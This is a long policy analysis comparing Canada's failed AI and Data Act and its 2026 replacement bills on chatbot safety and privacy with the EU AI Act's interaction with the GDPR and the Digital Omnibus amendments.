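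Perkins accused the Liberals of filibustering their own bill in five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings held before the summer, to block changes that the Privacy Commissioner had recommended. Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull denied this and said he had been asking officials for clarification. Champagne had just told *La Presse* that the opposition was responsible. By December, Lamoureux was conceding that both government and opposition members had taken part in an extensive filibuster.

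Parliament of Canada's *C-27* (2022), the official record of the bill's progress, lists 34 committee meetings, the last on 26 September. Three days before that meeting, the committee had agreed to resume work on the bill on 21 October and, unless it decided otherwise, to study nothing else until it finished. The October meeting did not happen. In the 13 meetings held after clause-by-clause study began, the committee did not finish clause 2, so it never reached AIDA in clause 39 or voted on the minister's seven classes or any other amendment to the AI act.

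### The last attempt to split the bill

By September, Masse had told the committee that it was probably impossible to get AIDA, the AI part of the bill, through both houses even if Parliament lasted its full term, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He thought the privacy part still had "legitimate life" if members could agree about the tribunal.

On 10 December 2024 he moved that the House allow the committee to split the bill in two, with the privacy and tribunal acts in one and AIDA in the other. In openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386*, he says that he asked many witnesses whether to split the bill and that the answer was a resounding yes, even from people who wanted an AI law. He named the Canadian Chamber of Commerce and the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic, a legal clinic, among those who wanted the split. The clinic wanted privacy and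 AI to be scrutinized separately because they had different implications for society.

Masse also read out the signatories of a joint letter sent in April, which asked the government to take AIDA back for public consultation and redrafting. They ranged from Amnesty International's Canadian section to the Macdonald-Laurier Institute think tank and a firearms group. Their request went further than splitting the bill, which would have kept AIDA in Parliament for the committee to study separately.

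Lamoureux defended keeping both subjects in one bill, which he called a holistic approach. He said that both mattered to Canadians and that splitting the bill could prevent one part from passing. He was still speaking at 2 p.m., when the time for that day's routine business ran out. The bill had not been split when the session ended four weeks later.

### Did bundling sink the AI act?

Bundling better explains why the committee never debated AIDA's text than why AIDA failed to become law. A separate AI bill could have had its own clause-by-clause study while members argued about the privacy tribunal. The April 2023 vote suggests the House would have sent such a bill to committee.

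The arrangement also made AIDA harder to replace. In the December debate, the Bloc's Sébastien Lemire said that ChatGPT had made the bill obsolete almost immediately, and asked why the government had not introduced a new version. Champagne could have withdrawn a separate AI bill and started again, but replacing AIDA meant dividing C-27, persuading the committee to delete clause 39, or restarting a privacy reform that had already failed once. He chose to amend AIDA instead, and the amendments then had to wait while the committee considered clause 2.

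The committee's own decisions also contributed to the delay. Members took the clauses in order. When Williams asked to postpone the first amendment, the chair replied that they would have to set aside all of clause 2 with it. That would have been inconvenient, but members could have reached the AI provisions that way, and they didn't do it at any later meeting either. A separate AI bill would probably have gone to the same committee, with the same minister and many of the same officials. It would have needed meeting time in September 2024, when members were debating batteries and start-up loans.

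Bill C-11, which also included a plan for a tribunal but had no AI provisions, died too. This is some evidence that the privacy reform could fail without them. The comparison is limited because an election ended C-11 after nine months, whereas C-27 had almost 31. C-11 shows how vulnerable any bill is when a government has no majority and Parliament may not last a full term, but we cannot infer from it how a privacy bill without AIDA would have done in the following Parliament.

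Other digital bills died on the same day as C-27. Bill C-63, on online harms, had not reached committee. Bill C-26, on cybersecurity, had passed the House and come back from the Senate with amendments. Both are imperfect comparisons because they were also bundles. C-63 combined rules for online platforms with changes to criminal and human rights law, and C-26 combined amendments to telecommunications law with a new act on critical computer systems. Still, the government had introduced C-26 in the same week as C-27, and C-26 came within a vote or two of becoming law. A bill with several parts could get most of the way through that Parliament if no part seriously divided the parties.

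AIDA's content would have caused trouble in any bill. Andrew Clement, in an article that Masse quoted, wrote that the government had drafted it too hastily and skipped the usual public consultation. Attaching it to a privacy reform that officials had discussed since 2018 may have made it easier to skip consultation, but ministers can also introduce a separate bill without consulting anyone. The act was also introduced five months before ChatGPT was released, and at first it had no duties for general-purpose systems.

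The second-reading majority is therefore weak evidence that a separate AIDA would have passed. The NDP and the Bloc voted for it in April 2023, but by December 2024 their members were describing it as badly drafted and out of date. The three opposition parties had six committee votes to the Liberals' five, so they could have rewritten or removed AIDA if the committee had reached it.

The timing of a split would have mattered a great deal. Splitting the bill in 2022 could have given AIDA its own committee study and perhaps time for a redraft. By December 2024, a split was a way to rescue the privacy act, and Lamoureux was probably right that one half of the bill would have been lost. Even the privacy act had little chance by then, because it still had to finish committee, pass the House and go through the Senate.

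Bundling may have hurt the privacy reform more than it hurt AIDA. Members spent hearings on AI that they could have spent on the privacy reform, which had been in preparation for years, and some of them might have accepted a standalone privacy bill in 2023. But the committee finally stalled over the tribunal, which had been part of the privacy reform from the beginning, so removing AIDA would not have resolved that dispute.

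## Why did Canada then put AI rules into two other bills?

The Liberals won the April 2025 election under a new leader, Mark Carney, who appointed Evan Solomon to the new post of minister of artificial intelligence. They did not bring AIDA back. On 4 June 2026 Carney launched a national AI strategy, which indicated that the government would deal with AI risks through targeted legislation rather than a standalone AI law, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36*.

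Two bills followed within eleven days. Bill C-34, an online-safety bill introduced on 10 June, includes duties for AI chatbots. Bill C-36, a privacy bill introduced on 15 June, includes rules on automated decisions.

The Government of Canada (2026) argued for C-34 by saying that existing laws respond to harm after it happens and that very little requires online services to prevent it. This is a reason to regulate chatbots, but it does not explain why the government dropped the rest of AIDA. The failure of C-27 probably had some influence on that decision. A new AI act would have reopened the arguments about which systems are "high-impact" and whether a minister should enforce the law. The government could regulate chatbots without settling either question.

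### Chatbots in the online-safety bill

C-34 returns to the subject of the failed online-harms bill, C-63, but leaves out that bill's changes to criminal and human rights law. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service as a publicly available AI system that holds human-like conversations, generates replies its maker has not fully written in advance, and can simulate a lasting relationship such as friendship, intimacy or therapy. Because the last condition depends on what a system can do, the definition probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps.

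The duties would apply only to chatbots with a "significant number" of users, a threshold cabinet would set by regulation. Cabinet could also designate a smaller chatbot that posed a significant risk of harm to people in Canada, or exempt systems that serve only a listed purpose, which might include customer service.

An operator would have to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that its chatbot gives users harmful content. The bill lists seven types, including child sexual abuse material, incitement to violence, and content that could lead a child to self-harm. The operator would also have to reduce the risk of certain chatbot behaviour, such as posing as a human, giving advice while pretending to be a doctor or lawyer, or encouraging suicide. This part also covers manipulative techniques that build a user's emotional attachment in a way that may cause them to withdraw socially or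 lose touch with reality.

The most specific duty applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available at that moment. Committee witnesses could usefully discuss whether an immediate interruption is always the safest response to someone in distress.

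Operators would also have to publish user guidelines, let users report problems, provide a contact person, submit a safety plan to the regulator, and build in child-protection features specified in regulations. Social media companies would separately have to label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio where labelling is reasonable and the content meets criteria in the regulations.

Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* points out that most of the implementation details would come in regulations the government has not yet proposed. Cabinet could add new types of harmful behaviour and require further safety measures. Even so, MPs can see more of what they are voting on than they could with the original AIDA. The bill describes the main duties of a chatbot operator, but not how many operators would have them.

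### Automated decisions in the privacy bill

C-36 would replace the business privacy law of 2000 with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. It is the government's third attempt, after C-11 and C-27, and it reuses much of C-27's privacy half. Gowling WLG's section-by-section comparison table, *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026), shows that the AI provisions are similar but not identical.

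Organisations would have to publish a general account of how they use automated systems to make predictions, recommendations or decisions that could have "a legal or similarly significant ..." on people. C-27 used the phrase "a significant impact", which may have been slightly broader. Anyone affected could ask in writing for an explanation of the result. The organisation would normally have 30 days to say what type of personal information the system used, where it came from, and the main reasons for the result.

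Unlike C-27, C-36 also requires the organisation to let the person make written representations to an employee who can review the result. For example, someone refused a loan could point out that the bank's software had used an old address or missed a source of income. However, the section does not explicitly require the employee to reconsider the decision, and it does not let people refuse automated decisions in advance.

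The bill would also expand the definition of personal information to include what an organisation infers about someone. If a shop's software guessed from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant, that guess would be personal information. The bill also restricts the use of personal data to charge individual customers higher prices, although The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* notes that the details are still missing.

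### The parts of AIDA that are missing

| | AIDA, with the minister's amendments | C-34 | C-36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | High-impact systems in seven classes, and general-purpose systems | Chatbots with many users or a significant risk of harm | Systems that make or assist decisions about people |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce risks of harm and bias | Reduce listed harms from content and behaviour | Disclose the system's use and explain its results |
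| Enforcer | The minister | A new commission | The same commission |

The clearest loss is the general duty to look for bias. AIDA would have required a lender to check whether its software rejected one ethnic group more often than another, if the system was high-impact. C-36's rules on automated decisions would not require this check, although the lender would have to explain a refusal to an applicant who asked. Human rights law already forbids discrimination, but an applicant who sees only her own result may be unable to tell that it occurred.

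The two bills would also cover some uses in AIDA's seven classes less fully. For instance, a hospital system that recommends treatments is not a chatbot under C-34 unless the public can hold conversations with it. C-36 might entitle a patient to an explanation if the privacy act applied to the hospital, but its automated-decision rules don't include a duty to report serious harm, as AIDA did.

The two bills also deal mainly with firms that use AI or offer it to the public. A company that trained a powerful model and sold it only to other businesses would probably have no chatbot duties under C-34. If a customer used the model to build a popular chatbot, the customer would be the operator. The amended AIDA's duties for general-purpose systems could have applied to the company that trained the model.

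These gaps result partly from the choice of bills. Rules on what a chatbot says to a child fit naturally in an online-safety bill, and a right to an explanation fits in a privacy bill. Rules on testing industrial control systems or frontier models have no obvious place in either. But the government could have introduced a third bill to cover testing, so it also seems to have decided to regulate less.

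### One regulator for both bills

C-34 would create the Digital Safety Commission of Canada. C-36 would add privacy to the commission's work and rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada. Blakes' *Third time's the charm* explains that the commission would enforce both the online-safety act and the privacy act.

Cabinet would choose one of the commission's members, other than the chairperson, as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. This commissioner would lead a privacy division with at least one other member and could start complaints and audits. The existing Privacy Commissioner would lose authority over businesses.

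Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* reports that C-36 has no tribunal. Instead, the bill at least partly separates investigation from punishment within the commission. The commission could let a panel or individual members issue compliance orders, but it could not delegate that power to the privacy commissioner. Officials had doubted that the Privacy Commissioner's office could separate the two functions. With a larger commission, MPs would no longer have to argue about whether to create a tribunal.

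Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* and Gowling WLG give the following maximum penalties. In each case, the higher of the two amounts applies.

| | Administrative penalty | Fine for certain offences |
|---|---|---|
| C-34 | C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue | C$20 million or 5% |
| C-36 | C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue | C$25 million or 5% |

The limit on an administrative penalty would be C$30 million for a company with C$1 billion in revenue and C$10 million for one with C$100 million. C-34 counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a multinational could not lower its limit by running a chatbot through a small Canadian subsidiary.

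Press reports of C-36's penalties differ because they describe different columns of this table. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) gives the first column. The Next Web gives the second and describes it as the amount the regulator could fine a company. That description is probably a mistake, since offences normally require a prosecution in court.

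By the test the Speaker applied in 2022, the two bills the government separated in 2026 are more closely connected than AIDA was to the rest of C-27. The Speaker gave AIDA a separate vote because it had only one cross-reference to the privacy acts. C-36 refers repeatedly to the commission's own act, including for its chairperson, internal divisions and annual report.

Separate bills should still make scrutiny easier. MPs can vote on each, and a dispute about privacy penalties need not stop a committee from studying the chatbot rules. But Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced C-34, while Solomon introduced C-36. If each bill goes to the committee that usually follows its sponsor's department, neither committee will review the whole plan for the regulator.

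### The dispute over the Privacy Commissioner

The main argument for a shared regulator is that the subjects overlap. A company whose chatbot stores children's conversations could have duties under both acts, and one regulator could investigate the chatbot's design and the use of the data together. It would also have powers the Privacy Commissioner lacks. Blakes describes the current commissioner as largely an ombudsman who cannot order a business to comply with the privacy law.

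This second advantage does not require a new body, because C-27 would have given the existing commissioner the power to make orders. Regulators whose work overlaps do not always need to merge, either. C-36 itself lets the commission make agreements with the telecommunications and competition regulators to coordinate and share information, and separate privacy and online-safety regulators, such as Australia's, could do the same.

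The digital-rights group OpenMedia wants enforcement to stay with the Privacy Commissioner. In *Fix Bill C-36*, a campaign letter to MPs, the group welcomes the bill's recognition of privacy as a fundamental right and its stronger rules on consent and deletion. But it objects that the new commission would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting foreign AI investment. The Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, is an agent of Parliament whose appointment both houses must confirm.

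The text of C-36 partly supports this concern. The commission would have to consult the minister when writing guidance on how it handles complaints, orders and penalties. The privacy commissioner would have to take account of economic growth, competition and innovation where relevant, along with children's best interests and the sensitivity of the data. A regulator might reasonably consider all of these, but a company resisting a penalty could also cite the economic factors in its defence.

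OpenMedia overstates the case when it says enforcement would pass to a single member of the commission, because the bill lets other members issue compliance orders. Legal 500 also describes the commission in C-34 as independent. Cabinet appointment does not by itself let ministers direct individual cases, and members' independence in practice would depend heavily on the rules for their terms and removal.

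Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has also drawn attention to the transfer of privacy oversight to a larger commission with several mandates, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36* (2026). A commission dealing with urgent cases of child abuse material might give less time to an ordinary complaint about an automated loan decision. The same site reports that the Canadian Civil Liberties Association criticises the bill's broad exceptions and thinks it does too little about documented harms from AI. Keeping the Privacy Commissioner would not address those criticisms.

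A commission would probably enforce the chatbot duties more independently than a minister would have enforced AIDA. For automated decisions, however, C-36 would put an officer chosen by cabinet in place of one chosen with Parliament's approval.

### When the rules could take effect

The House rose for the summer in June before MPs had begun second-reading debate on either bill. The official record for C-36, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), still showed no second-reading activity in late August. Rijo reported on 19 September, two days before the House was due to return, that the bill's fate depended on the autumn session.

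Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports Geist's estimate that the privacy reform will not take effect until about 2030. This seems plausible, because C-36 has to pass second reading, committee study, report stage and third reading in the House, and then the Senate. C-27 never got past its House committee.

If both bills became law at the end of 2027, Cabinet would then have to appoint the commission's members and choose the privacy commissioner. The commission would need staff, offices and procedures, and would have to consult on its enforcement guidance. The government would also have to write regulations, for instance on the programmes that certify companies' privacy practices. All this could reasonably take two years, until the start of 2030. Officials could save some time by drafting regulations while Parliament was considering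 the bills.

The chatbot duties could also take years, because cabinet must first decide how many users a chatbot must have for the law to apply. Legal 500 expects C-34's changes to be several years away even if Parliament passes the bill quickly. Since both bills rely on the same commission, a long dispute over online safety could delay the privacy reform too. The next federal election is due by October 2029, and any bill still before Parliament when the election is called will lapse.

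## How does Europe's separate AI act work beside its privacy law?

Canada tried to pass a privacy law and an AI act together, but neither became law. The European Union passed them separately, with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and the AI Act in 2024. The two EU laws cover many of the same firms and much of the same software, so Europe is a good place to see how a standalone AI act fits beside an older privacy law.

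### Why the EU wrote a separate act

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and received 1,215 responses. It then compared several ways of regulating AI, as Australia's government did four years later. The options included a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, and a single act covering either high-risk uses or all AI. The Commission chose a single act that would put most duties on high-risk uses. Its internal review board rejected the first impact assessment in December 2020 and approved a revised version the following March.

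The main argument for an EU-wide act was economic. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) says in its preamble that AI systems move easily between countries and that some member states were already considering their own rules. Without a common law, a developer might have faced 27 different sets of requirements. The act therefore stops member states from restricting AI systems in ways it does not authorise.

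The Commission could have proposed amending the GDPR instead. But like most privacy laws, the GDPR covers only personal data, and it puts most of its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

The Commission borrowed the AI Act's method from product-safety law. EU rules on lifts, toys and medical devices set general safety requirements, and manufacturers must check their products against these before selling them, usually using detailed technical standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk AI systems. The provider, the EU's term for a developer, must assess risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. For the high-risk uses that the act lists separately from physical products, most providers check their own compliance, and only biometric systems such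 as face recognition may need an outside assessor.

*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, says this method may not suit human rights. An engineer can test whether a lift's brakes hold, but there is no equally accepted test of whether an AI system treats people fairly.

The choice of method also reflects the EU's limited powers. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it, and they have no article on AI. Most of the act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that help the internal market work. Legislators also relied on Article 16, which covers personal data, for rules on three uses of AI in law enforcement: remote biometric identification, assessing the risk an individual poses, and using biometric data to sort people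 into categories. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from parts of EU justice policy, so some of these rules do not bind them.

The AI Act is based on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, but it also aims to protect rights. That legal basis helps explain why the act contains many more rules about the sale of AI systems than about what individuals can demand.

### Three years of amendments

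The European Parliament first had to decide which committee would lead on the bill. Its internal market committee usually handles product rules, while its civil liberties committee handles data protection and had led on the GDPR. After months of argument, Parliament's leaders made the two committees jointly responsible at the end of 2021 and gave the industry, legal affairs and culture committees a say over particular parts. The members who knew privacy law best therefore helped lead on a product-safety bill that could easily have bypassed them.

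Members proposed more than 3,000 amendments in committee. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a little over three years after the Commission proposed it.

The bill changed a great deal before it became law. The Commission's draft, like the first version of Canada's AIDA, had no separate duties for general-purpose AI. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, both added some. Parliament also proposed a right to an explanation and an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights. The final act includes both, although the assessment applies to fewer organisations than Parliament proposed.

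Parliament, the Council and the Commission usually agree final texts in closed meetings called trilogues. In December 2023, in a session lasting three days, they settled some of the most important questions, including the rules on general-purpose models and police use of face recognition. Outside experts could not comment on the full compromise until after the deal.

The AI Act probably took a long time to pass more because of how the EU makes major laws than because it was a standalone act. The GDPR spent more than four years in the same institutions and attracted nearly 4,000 amendments. But a standalone act did let MEPs use their committee time on AI, whereas Canadian MPs first had to resolve a dispute about privacy penalties.

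### A bank buys a credit-scoring system

The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, with two exceptions. One lets firms use certain sensitive data to detect bias, and the other lets them reuse personal data in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new systems. Otherwise, an organisation that uses AI on personal data must comply with both laws.

Suppose a bank buys software that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Under the GDPR, the bank is the controller of its applicants' data, and the software company is normally a controller too if it trained the system on people's credit records.

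The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Providers of some listed systems can avoid the high-risk duties by showing that their systems pose no significant risk. A credit-scoring company cannot do this, because the exemption excludes systems that profile individuals.

The main duties under the two laws are as follows. Those under the AI Act do not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

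| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Provider needs a legal ground for using personal data in training | Provider manages risks, checks data and assesses compliance |
| Before first use | Bank assesses risks to people from its use of their data | Bank assesses effects on fundamental rights |
| When someone applies | Bank explains what data it uses and why | Bank says it is using a high-risk system |
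| When the bank decides | Limits on solely automated decisions | Human oversight of the system |
| After a refusal | Information about the logic, and a human review in some cases | Explanation of the system's role |

#### Two impact assessments

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. Automatically scoring people to decide on their loans clearly qualifies, so the bank has to describe what it plans to do with the data, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, and set out how it will reduce the risks.

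The AI Act's fundamental-rights impact assessment applies to fewer organisations, mainly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. The bank has to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could harm, who will oversee it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong.

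Graux and colleagues point out that "high risk" has different meanings in the two laws. Under the GDPR, it depends on the likelihood and severity of harm in the particular case, whereas the AI Act lists whole categories of use. If a bank tested the software on old applications without affecting any real loan, the test might pose little risk under the GDPR, even though the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk.

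The AI Act is designed to limit repetition. If the data protection assessment already covers a point, the fundamental-rights assessment only has to supplement it. A bank could therefore write one document with two parts, but it would still have to satisfy two authorities, which might disagree about whether it was good enough.

#### Who made the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain a human review, give their point of view and contest the result.

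In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22, and the lender would be unable to explain a score it had not produced.

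SCHUFA scored individual people and sent the results to lenders. The company in our example only supplies software, which the bank runs to score applicants, so the *SCHUFA* ruling would probably not make the company responsible for the bank's loan decisions. The AI Act adds most to the GDPR in this situation, because it gives the company duties just for selling the system.

The ruling also makes it harder for the bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score. If the employee almost always follows the software, a court may well treat the decision as automated.

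#### What the bank has to explain

The Court of Justice ruled on explanations in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, how the agency had actually used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough. The agency could instead show her how different data would have changed the outcome. For example, our bank might tell an applicant that she would have passed with an income €200 a month higher.

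The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court said that a company that makes this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

The AI Act lets people ask the deployer of an AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions based on most of the listed high-risk systems, if the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

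Applicants therefore rely mainly on the GDPR when the software effectively decides. The AI Act's right matters more when a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, because Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover that decision. An applicant may not know which happened, so the bank would be sensible to use one explanation procedure for both.

#### Sensitive data and bias

To check whether the software rejects one ethnic group more often than another, the bank needs to know applicants' ethnicity. The GDPR forbids using such data, along with data on health, religion and some other subjects, unless an exception applies.

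The 2024 version of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Graux and colleagues thought this did not give providers an independent legal basis under the GDPR, so a firm might feel pressure to test for bias without being sure it could lawfully use the data. Legislators have since tried to settle the point in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which describes the rule as a legal basis and extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, such as the bank, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems.

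An organisation may use the data only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not do the job. It must secure the data, keep other parties from accessing them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. The limit on access could cause difficulty in our example, because the bank has the applicants and the software company has the model. The bank could test its own decisions for bias, but it apparently could not send the sensitive records to the company to fix the model. The wider rule also doesn't oblige the bank to test anything.

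#### When the software changes

If the software company later issues a major update, it may have to assess compliance again. Graux and colleagues find it unclear whether a deployer must then redo its own two assessments, even though it did not make the change and may not fully understand it. If so, every bank using the software could repeat much of the same work and reach different conclusions. Otherwise, the deployer's assessments will soon be out of date.

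Requests to delete data raise another difficulty. An applicant can in some circumstances ask the bank to erase her data, but the AI Act requires the bank to keep the system's logs for a time. If the provider used her record in training, removing its influence from the model may be impossible, and neither law explains how a firm should do this.

### Are the duties really duplicates?

Graux and colleagues conclude that EU digital laws are reasonable individually but very complex together. They expect small firms to struggle with this complexity more than multinationals do. They also worry that a data protection authority and an AI regulator could investigate the same conduct, ask for the same information and order different remedies. In a regulatory sandbox, one country might accept a test using health data while another required each person's consent.

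But the same study gives the main reply to this criticism. The GDPR controls what organisations do with people's data, while the AI Act concerns the safety and design of systems. Merging the duties would save paperwork but could weaken the separate purpose of each law. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, similarly describes the AI Act as product-safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly protects a fundamental right. Our bank could collect all its data lawfully and still buy inaccurate software, or use accurate software on data it had no right to hold.

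The evidence of duplication is mostly legal analysis. When the study appeared in October 2025, the AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, so nobody could measure what firms spent complying with them. Parliament's industry committee had also commissioned the study with European competitiveness in mind. In the bank's case, the overlap looks manageable within a single set of documents. Conflicting decisions by different authorities would be a more serious problem.

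Officials have tried to reduce that risk with guidance. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection board (EDPB) and supervisor (EDPS) said that the board was writing guidelines with the Commission on how the two laws interact. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*, reported that the Commission said in March it would not delay the guidelines until legislators finished amending the AI Act. The draft had still not appeared by June. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* expected it soon, with a final version possible by the end of the year.

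Putting the AI rules into the GDPR might have avoided some of this work, because the law would have had one set of definitions and one group of regulators. But the rules would have covered fewer systems and firms.

### Two omnibus bills for two laws

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the AI Act through one bill and the GDPR through another. The GDPR bill also covered online privacy, cybersecurity and data sharing, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*.

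The most likely reason was the deadline for the AI Act's high-risk rules. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready, so legislators had to change the date before it arrived. An article on Mondaq observed that this could make the AI bill move faster than usual. The proposed changes to the GDPR had no such deadline and were always likely to meet more opposition.

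#### What the AI bill delayed

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI bill in May 2026. It moved the start of most high-risk duties as follows.

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone systems in listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the start to depend partly on when standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start dates. The deal fixed the dates instead, so firms at least know when they must comply. Parliament approved the text on 16 June (Council of the EU, *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading*, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

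The delay affects the bank for longer than the table shows. If the software company puts its system on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. The company can keep selling copies of the same model without meeting those duties, which could give it a reason not to improve an old system. High-risk systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

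Meanwhile, the GDPR continues to apply, along with the rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Applicants probably cannot rely on the AI Act's right to an explanation before December 2027. Legislators did not formally delay the right, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until then.

#### What else the bill changed

The AI bill also reduced other duties. Firms must now take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. By August 2027, the Commission must decide where it can limit the AI Act's requirements because another product-safety law already gives at least equal protection. Legislators moved machinery almost entirely into its own safety law, which will have to include equivalent AI requirements.

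These changes address overlap with product law but leave most of the overlap with the GDPR in place. The bank gets a longer deadline and clearer permission to test for bias, but no similar procedure exists for removing AI Act duties that repeat data protection duties.

Legislators added one significant restriction to the Commission's proposal. Since 2 December 2026, the act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban does not cover general image tools whose providers have reasonable and adequate safeguards against such use. The ban fits the subject of the AI Act, so it was not a rider in the usual sense. But the August deadline made the bill hard to reject, which probably helped the ban become law quickly.

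#### The GDPR bill is still in Parliament

Member governments agreed their position on the other bill on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that final negotiations cannot start until Parliament settles its own position. Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign site that scores politicians on privacy.

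The hardest dispute was about the definition of personal data. The Commission wanted the GDPR to say that data are not necessarily personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The data protection authorities warned that this would significantly narrow the law's scope, and member governments rejected it. But the governments supported changes that would make it easier to train AI models on personal data, including some sensitive data, subject to safeguards.

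Another of the Commission's proposals would let a firm such as the bank use the contract exception in Article 22 even if an employee could have made the decision instead. This would make it easier to automate loan decisions, although applicants could still ask for a human review.

Splitting the package seems to have worked for the AI bill, which became law in about eight months. If the Commission had combined it with the GDPR changes, the high-risk rules might have started in August 2026, before firms had the standards they needed. It is unclear how much of the speed came from the split, because the AI bill was also more urgent and less controversial than the GDPR changes. The split was also incomplete, because the AI bill contains a data protection measure, the rule on sensitive data and bias.

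#### Simplification without a full impact assessment

The Commission prepared the Digital Omnibus much less thoroughly than the original AI Act. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported that the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment before proposing the Omnibus. The article also described a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used their right to obtain their personal data to defend their rights at work.

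The Commission invited comments in autumn 2025 and presented many of its changes as technical, but whether they were is disputed. *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), written for Parliament's internal market committee, separated administrative simplification from changes of substance. Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”* reported that this analysis supported critics who saw the package as deregulation. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman had also found maladministration in how the Commission prepared several earlier urgent proposals, including one on companies' sustainability reporting.

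The lack of an assessment is easier to excuse for a change of date than for a new definition of personal data. The Commission faced a deadline for the high-risk rules, and legislators could see that the standards were missing. It had no comparable reason to hurry a change to the scope of the GDPR. Separate bills let Parliament and the Council examine the second proposal more slowly, but did not make the Commission prepare either proposal more carefully.

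### Two bills on liability

The EU also tried both a general and an AI-specific vehicle for compensating people for harm. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a revised Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive. A directive sets goals that member states must put into their own national laws. The product directive passed in 2024, and the Commission withdrew the AI proposal in 2025.

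The revised Product Liability Directive replaces a law from 1985 and states that software, including AI, is a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes it too hard to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can in some cases presume either. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. It applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026, but excludes free open-source software developed outside a business.

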